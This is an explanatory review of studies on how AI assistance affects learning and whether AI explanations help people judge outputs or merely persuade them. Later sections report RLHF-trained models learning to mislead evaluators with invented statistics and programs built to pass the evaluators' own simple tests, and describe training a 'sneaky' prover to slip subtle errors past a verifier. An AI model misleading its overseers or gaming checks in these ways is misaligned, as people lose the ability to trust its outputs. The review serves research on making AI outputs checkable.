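The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. So they dropped 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. The second trial fixed this with a pretest that everyone took alone, and the gap shrank to 6 points, or less than a fifth of one problem on a three-problem test. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

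In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5%.

Differences between the people could account for all of the 11-point gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers, because people chose how to use the AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Neither of these groups had got any help from the AI, so its help can't explain the difference. People who ignore a sidebar that offers answers are probably keener or better at fractions than average, even though a pretest of three easy problems found no reliable difference.

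Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to feel that unaided work takes too long, and so give up sooner. Missed practice might explain the results just as well. The control group worked through every problem alone and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group asked the AI for answers. Participants also earned the same whatever they scored and could skip problems without penalty, so they had less reason to keep trying than an employee whose manager is waiting for a reply.

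*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle trial that measured speed as well as accuracy. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose for themselves whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. The more useful finding is that people worked faster with the AI than they could afterwards without it, so a manager who judged them by their AI-assisted work would have expected too much.

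### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, used a task closer to ordinary work. They asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew.

Some of the engineers had a sidebar AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest coded by hand. Everyone had 35 minutes and knew that a quiz would follow. They took the quiz without AI.

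Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells a coding assistant, reported that people with the AI assistant scored 50% on the quiz and people without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be chance. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

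| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
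| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as those who coded by hand, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The top row is the most interesting for anyone who has to defend an output, because those people let the AI finish the job and only then tried to understand it. But that row has only two people, and Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, fairly calls such scores "statistically meaningless". Better programmers may also ask better questions, so the table can't show that the questions raised anyone's score.

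The newsletter also objects that the quiz left out writing code, the task AI helps with most, and that a 35-minute tutorial is weak evidence about lasting skill. The objection about the tutorial is a good one. The lack of code writing matters less here, because an engineer whose colleagues question her code has to read it, explain it and find its errors.

### A chatbot that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that compared giving students hints with giving them answers. The researchers assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise with a plain version of GPT-4 that worked like ChatGPT, a tutoring version that gave hints without the answer, or no AI. The trial took place in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish school and covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted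 generative AI harms high school math learning*.

Students who practiced with the plain chatbot got grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those who practiced with the tutoring version got grades 127% higher. On a later test without AI, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, which would mean an average of about 50 out of 100 if the control group averaged 60. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that the tutoring group only matched the control group.

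This is better evidence for hints than the fraction trial, because the students didn't choose their version. But the hints mainly prevented harm. Students with the tutoring version did more than twice as well in practice but learned no more than students who worked alone, so doing well in practice was a poor guide to learning even when the chatbot didn't give the answers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a more positive result from a tutoring trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some saw a pre-written hint, while others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. A human tutor approved or rewrote each of LearnLM's messages.

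On a second try at the same question, 93% of pupils succeeded after help from LearnLM, 91% after help from a human tutor and 65% after a written hint. Pupils also faced a harder test, the first question on the next topic, without any help on it. On that question, 66% of those helped by LearnLM succeeded, compared with 61% of those helped by a human tutor and 56% of those given a written hint. LearnLM's advantage over written hints is solid, but its advantage over human tutors could be due to chance.

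Both organisations have an interest in the result, and tutors supervised LearnLM throughout. They sent about three quarters of its messages unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had had enough. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. An employee who is short of time would probably feel the same.

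### When an ordinary chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half the lab groups could use AI. Then, without AI, everyone took a short test and came back about a week later for another test and another essay.

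| | No AI allowed | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |

Students who had been allowed AI the first time also wrote better essays alone a week later, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains are modest. The first test had only five questions, so 7 points is about a third of a question.

Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. About 9% had it write for them, and their advantage in essay quality had disappeared a week later. This group was probably fewer than ten people, and they too had chosen how to use AI.

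ChatGPT helped these students, but an AI assistant seems to have held back the engineers learning Trio. One likely reason is what people did with the time they saved. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their results. Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The engineers were told to work as fast as possible. The tests also differed, with students remembering facts about carbon capture and engineers finding bugs. None of these trials varied the instructions and the type of test separately, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

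Some earlier trials found no harm from AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator wrote code without it a day later about as well as those who had trained alone (61% and 63%).

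Trials with working adults have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the assistant's draft was better than their own.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trial. In the first, researchers decide what kind of help people get. In the second, they decide only who has access and then observe how people use it. The first kind, here mainly the Turkish trial, firmly supports the claim that hints work better than answers. The trials with engineers and undergraduates also support it, but less firmly, because they are of the second kind.

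### Reading a summary instead of the source

People often have to defend a report they know only from an AI summary. Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, asked 195 people aged 18 to 22 to read five passages from the ACT, a US admissions test. Each person read one passage without AI and one with each of four AI tools: a summary that replaced the passage, an outline that broke it into sections under headings, a chatbot that answered questions about it, and a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed it with the reader. They then answered ten questions without being able to look back.

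The researchers split people by their score on the passage they read without AI. The last column combines the two groups, weighted by size.

| | Weaker readers | Stronger readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 83% | 69% |
| Summary | 55% | 67% | 62% |
| Outline | 60% | 72% | 68% |
| Question-answering chatbot | 56% | 75% | 68% |
| Socratic chatbot | 63% | 76% | 71% |

Chance explains much of the apparent pattern in which every tool helped weak readers and hurt strong ones. Some people score badly on one passage because they were unlucky or found the topic dull, and they would do better on the next one with or without a tool, just as lucky people would do worse. Splitting people by their SAT or ACT scores avoids this problem. The only effects that remain are that the Socratic chatbot helped people with low scores and people who had taken neither test, and the summary hurt people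 with high scores.

The combined column suggests the same thing more simply. People who read only the summary scored about 6 points lower than when they read the passage, and the other tools made little difference. This is unsurprising, since a summary leaves things out and the questions covered the whole passage. But a manager can also ask about the whole report, and an employee who has read only the summary won't know what it left out.

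Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes a larger project that comes closer to having people use what they learned. In seven experiments, more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening from either a chatbot's digest or ordinary web sources. Those who read the digests learned faster, but they then gave advice with fewer concrete facts. Other people rated that advice as less informative and less worth following.

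### Explaining work that is already finished

People can defend work they couldn't have produced alone, so lower unaided scores don't directly show that they can't defend what they handed in. The scores are more relevant to questions like "What would happen at $12?", which require the employee to apply her memo's reasoning to a new case.

A few studies ask people about their own finished work. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short programming tasks to work on with either ChatGPT or a search engine without AI features. The researchers then took the code away and asked the students ten questions about programming concepts and the details of their own solutions.

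| | Search engine | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 69% | 89% |
| Answers straight afterwards | 53% | 41% |
| Answers 48 hours later | 52% | 39% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code | 85% | 48% |
| Share of the code they called their own | 81% | 45% |

The students with ChatGPT handed in better code but knew less about it. The gap in knowledge barely changed over two days, so they don't seem to have forgotten faster. They had probably learned less to begin with, since they spent about 16 minutes on the tasks and the others spent 24. But this was partly a memory test, and an engineer who has to explain her code can normally look at it. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai et al., 2025) describes a similar result from a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who wrote essays with AI were worse at recalling what they had just written.

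Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar program, first alone and then with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Some of the questions they answered afterwards, such as how the program would behave without a certain block of code, test understanding well. With Copilot, the students did the tasks better but understood the program no better. They already knew the program a little by the time they used Copilot, so their understanding should have improved anyway. Copilot may therefore have hindered it, though 15 people are too few to be sure. The students who understood most were much more likely to write some code and then go back to look at it.

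The study closest to a real defence is *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), which examined 247 students on code they had submitted for an operating systems course. The students could use AI for the assignments. In the exam, an AI examiner asked each student three questions about specific lines, with the code on the screen, and made its follow-up questions easier after weak answers and harder after strong ones. The students had 16 minutes and typed their answers.

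How well students explained their code had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), but it did correlate with their grades across the whole degree (0.42). AI models scored both the code and the explanations, though, and the researchers didn't compare those scores with human examiners' judgement.

The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the mismatch. Sarne and colleagues cite research from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their code.

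People may understand AI-assisted work better if they expect to be questioned about it. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a course in which students may use AI but must defend their code aloud. The teacher removes the comments before the defence, because AI tools write fluent ones that a student could read out. The paper argues that a student who practises with an AI until she can answer such questions has gained the understanding the course was meant to teach. It doesn't test this against a group with no defence to prepare for, but the idea is sensible, and an employee could practise with her assistant in the same way before a meeting.

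### Months of use

Almost all these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show what happens to people who use AI every day. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand their coursework and less critical thinking. These self-reports show only a correlation. Routine use may weaken these habits, but students who already cared little about why a method works may also be more inclined to let an AI do their homework.

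*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) instead uses records of behaviour from 10,419 people on a competitive programming website. A style of practice that suggests AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competitions. The researchers had to infer who used AI, and this finding is also a correlation.

### Skills that people no longer need

Losing a skill may not matter if the person never needs it again. Al-Refai and colleagues mention a dyslexic student who questioned how far people should still learn to spell when an AI can correct their mistakes. The question is reasonable, since the software is nearly always available and nobody asks a writer to justify a spelling.

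The objection holds when the tool will always be available for the task and the person doesn't need the skill for anything else, including checking the tool. The employee can safely forget how to multiply 920 by 11, because a calculator will do it and a wrong result would be easy to catch.

Liu and colleagues reply that children need to learn fractions before they can learn algebra, even if fractions may seem like a job for a calculator. This argument is strong for children but weaker for the adults in the experiment, many of whom will never need algebra again. Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the Turkish trial, makes the broader point in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch may never build the basic skills they need to use them well.

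For the engineers, the objection is weakest on finding errors in code, where the gap was largest, because someone who can't find errors can't check what the assistant wrote. This matters less at a company with good automated tests, or proofs that its software won't crash. Its engineers would still need to understand the code to explain to a customer why it did the wrong thing without crashing.

It also matters whether a person has lost a skill or never had it. A pricing manager who has estimated elasticities for 20 years and now leaves the work to an assistant still knows that an elasticity of −0.8 is a guess about customers, and roughly what would change it. A new employee who has only received finished memos may not know there is anything to ask about. She could take the assistant into the meeting and pass the manager's questions on to it, but the manager could ask it directly.

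## Whether explanations and polish help people judge or only persuade them

Before the meeting, the employee could ask the assistant why sales would fall by only 80 units. Suppose it replies that the company's customers are loyal and few rivals sell anything similar. She can give her manager that reason if it is true, but the reply would read just as well if it were false, and she might then become more confident in a wrong number. A model can often write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, so an explanation can lead people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

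### Two acceptance rates

To tell whether explanations help people judge, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Overall accuracy can mislead. If 80 of an assistant's 100 memos are right, a reader who accepts all of them will be right 80% of the time without catching any of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Right memos accepted | Wrong memos accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
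|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 56 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 80% | 80% | 68 |
| Explanation that helps people judge | 80% | 40% | 76 |

The persuasive explanation leads to 12 more correct decisions because people accept more memos, and most memos are right. Accepting all 100 unread would give 80 correct decisions. People are no better at telling right memos from wrong ones with this explanation. Only the last explanation creates a difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong memos. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a formal measure of *error verifiability*, which concerns this ability to tell right from wrong.

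In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates who knew some of the science on an Indian engineering entrance exam but would struggle to solve its problems. Each person judged eight answers that the model DeepSeek R1 gave to exam problems, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

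| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the model's working | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's working and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers, and the two-sided arguments lowered it. But the full working produced as large a gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the two-sided arguments did. Each acceptance rate is also based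 on about 100 judgements, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a less favourable result. People who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

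### Reading the article, a passage or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check a model's answers. They had a model extract facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. They then replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, such as Alberta instead of Scotland, and asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each. A third could open the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked as most relevant, and the rest saw an explanation written by a model.

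| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the others if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations were clearly worse at spotting wrong answers and about as confident as everyone else. The harm came mainly from longer answers that combined several details. For simple facts, such as a location, the type of aid made no reliable difference to accuracy.

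The experiment probably makes explanations look more dangerous than they are. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. People have good reason to trust what they think is an independent check, and the participants couldn't open the article to see for themselves. A fairer test would have asked the model to look for errors.

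Which aid works best also depends on how often the answers are wrong. If people reacted the same way at any error rate, explanations would produce more correct judgements than the whole article when fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong. At a 10% error rate, people would be right about 92% of the time with explanations and about 89% with the article. But people with explanations would accept 60% of the wrong answers. That might be fine for a reading list, but a lawyer checking citations would do better with the article.

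### Feeling that one understands

Some studies ask people how well they understand an explanation without testing whether they do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of the factors behind an AI's predictions, with and without an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the chart. The explanations modestly raised people's ratings of their own understanding (by 0.35 points on a five-point scale) and their trust in the AI (by 0.26). The gain in perceived understanding was largest for people who had seen few such charts before.

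These people may have understood the charts better, but the experiment can't show it, because nobody asked them to predict or explain anything. People also rated their understanding of zippers highly until they had to explain how one works. The experiment also doesn't show whether trust rose more for predictions that deserved it. The charts explain predictions, so a person could read one correctly and still not know whether the prediction is right.

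*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations of an AI's choices raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Twenty-seven people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's choice, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence barely moved after the choice but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five after the explanation.

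### The cost of checking

Two older sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had used AIs far more accurate than the people they advised. In such studies, an explanation could raise people's scores just by making them follow the AI more often. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admissions test.

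People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't reliably help more than just showing how confident the AI was. On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of its answer. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes on them were easy to spot.

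Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a better result with mazes. People had to choose which of four exits was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

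The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help. In one version, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

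Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true elasticity is −1.2, in which case raising the price loses $320 in revenue. If looking up past sales would reveal this 90% of the time, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $320, or $57.60. At a wage of $45 an hour, that justifies about 77 minutes of work. If the employee can only redo the sums, and doing so might reveal a problem 5% of the time, the check is worth $3.20, which justifies about four minutes of work.

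An explanation can help readers judge an output by making it easier to check or by making a check more likely to reveal an error. It can also make an error seem less likely than it is, so that people check less than they should. The answer about loyal customers has only this second effect, unless it comes with something the employee can look up.

This account reconciles the two sets of results fairly well. Deciding whether a highlighted phrase really makes a beer review positive takes about as much effort as reading the review, but following a line drawn through a large maze is much quicker than solving it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, extends the argument to 29 results from earlier research. In the five where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the others the combination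 did not, and the remaining three were unclear. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The mazes also made wrong answers unusually easy to spot, because each one came with a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall. When an assistant guesses an elasticity of −0.8, the user sees no such mistake.

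Newer models can sometimes write explanations that help people judge whether an answer is right. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, groups of 20 people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was right, people who saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 chose its answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Explanations didn't help in this way on the visual puzzles.

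The effort of checking may also explain this difference. A reader can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but has to translate a description of a pattern back into a picture, as people did with the written directions for the mazes. That effort doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on the LSAT. Experts wrote the explanations in that study, so the reason could be that the explanations were better, or it could be luck in such small groups.

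### Training a model to win approval

Training an assistant with a preference model, which predicts what people will approve of, is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can reward answers that only seem right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

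| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, their judgments were by then less accurate than chance.

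The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them than on the original model's (558 seconds instead of 540), but those programs were harder to read. Some of the wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

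In a pilot study for the programming experiment, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Models got no extra reward for handling the hard cases, which explains the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the trained models misled people far less often. The danger therefore seems to come from rewarding the wrong thing, and training that rewards checkability is one attempt to fix it. An independent check also provides less evidence that an output is correct if the model has been trained to pass similar checks.

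A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports a related effect. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got an evaluator's top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But in a test called Marketplace, misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Unlike the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this study didn't measure whether people became worse at spotting wrong answers.

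Neither study tested the assistants in use at the end of 2026, so the size of the effect in them is unclear. Approval-based training may not always make things worse, since the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had little effect on how common disempowering answers were.

### Persuading people with more facts

Experiments on political persuasion show how convincing a large number of facts can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

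Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (about 30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

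The false claims were probably a by-product. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no link between false claims and greater persuasion. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one study, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four former world champions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

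People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the impression that the speaker had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. But most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

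Models may be making more claims than before. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 experiments. According to the paper's full title, disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade makes it less persuasive.

All these models had instructions to persuade, and most of the issues had no agreed answer, so the results don't show that an assistant asked for a balanced memo would mislead anyone. A memo would probably persuade less than a conversation, since conversations in the 2025 experiments were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Still, a memo with 30 facts about the market might make a manager feel well informed even if nobody had checked them, and the employee would then have to defend them all.

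### Features that make an answer easier to judge

An assistant can give readers something to check as well as something to believe.

| Feature | In the price memo |
|---|---|
| A source | A link to the sales figures behind the −0.8 |
| A stated assumption | "This assumes an elasticity of −0.8, and revenue falls if it is stronger than about −0.91." |
| A test to run | "We should sell about 920 units at $11. Below 910, we are losing revenue." |
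| The strongest counterargument | "A rival could sell a similar product for $10." |

Some of the best evidence supports showing people sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. In the comparison by Irons and colleagues, people who saw passages from the article caught the most errors, although they also rejected more right answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that crowdworkers relied too much on a model's explanations when the explanations were wrong, and warned against replacing the source passages with them.

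A source helps only if it exists, supports the claim and gets read. The *Perconti* case in the Delaware brief was real but concerned something else. A short quotation of the relevant passage would make such mistakes easier to spot, if the assistant copies it accurately.

The maze experiments are good evidence for including a test, because anybody can check the answer by following the highlighted route. But tests can mislead, as the programs that passed evaluators' own tests show. The most useful tests are ones that a wrong answer would probably fail and that the model can't influence, such as comparing the forecast with next month's sales.

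The evidence on counterarguments is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues sometimes explained both the AI's first and second choices, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. A model can also write a convincing objection to a correct answer. Still, the manager may well raise the strongest objection, so the employee has good reason to want it in advance.

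Stated assumptions have the least direct evidence of helping people judge an output. None of these experiments tested them alone, and the study by Ghosh and colleagues, which asked people questions about a plan's assumptions, was inconclusive. The main reason to expect them to help is that looking up one number is much easier than deciding whether a whole memo is right. Researchers could test this by giving people price memos with and without the line about elasticity, making the −0.8 wrong in half of them, and counting how many right and wrong memos people accept.

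## How assistants could be trained to give outputs people can check

An assistant that states its assumptions only when asked won't help a user who doesn't know what to ask. Developers would have to train it to state them by default, but Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval can make wrong answers harder to spot. Some researchers have instead tried rewarding a model when a weaker model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and others when a reader can do something new after reading an explanation.

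### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The larger one, the *prover*, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems. The *verifier*, usually about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computing power, scores how convincing each solution is. It stands in for a person, who may also be less capable than the model they are checking.

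The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts. These should be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. The sneaky prover is also told that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

The aim is checkability, which has two parts. Let *π*(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v* the verifier's score, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right).

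- *Completeness*: for every *x*, *π*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every *x* and every prover *π′* from the same family of models, if *π′*(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, *π′*(*x*)) = 0.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so the definition needs both parts. Real models never satisfy either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues require only that the prover is usually right and the verifier is hard to fool. They prove that, with provers of unlimited ability, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but training real models is not guaranteed to reach it.

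The researchers use problems with known answers and give half to each model, so that the two never train on the same problem. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds' provers, half of them right and half wrong.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. Train a fresh prover against that verifier, giving it one of the two roles at random.
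4. Stop when the wrong sneaky solutions score as high as the right helpful ones, and add the new solutions to the collection.

The verifier learns by comparing pairs of solutions to the same problem. If it gives the right one a score of 2 and the wrong one 0, the training method converts that gap into an 88% probability that the right one ranks higher, then adjusts the verifier to raise that probability.

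Early sneaky solutions were easy to reject. One problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a boy sold 60% of them, and the solution included speculation about pressure from his relatives. A later solution contained an arithmetic error that a reader in a hurry could easily miss. The problem was about two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that they needed four gallons instead of three and should pay $100 each instead of $75.

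### How the reward works

For each problem, the prover writes several solutions in the same role, and the verifier scores them. *V′* is a solution's score minus the group's average score.

- If *V′* is above zero and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is *V′*.
- If *V′* is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −*V′*.
- If *V′* is zero or less, the reward is −1.

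Suppose four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the average is 0.5. The first is wrong and the second is right.

| Score | *V′* | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Wrong | −1.5 | 1.5 |
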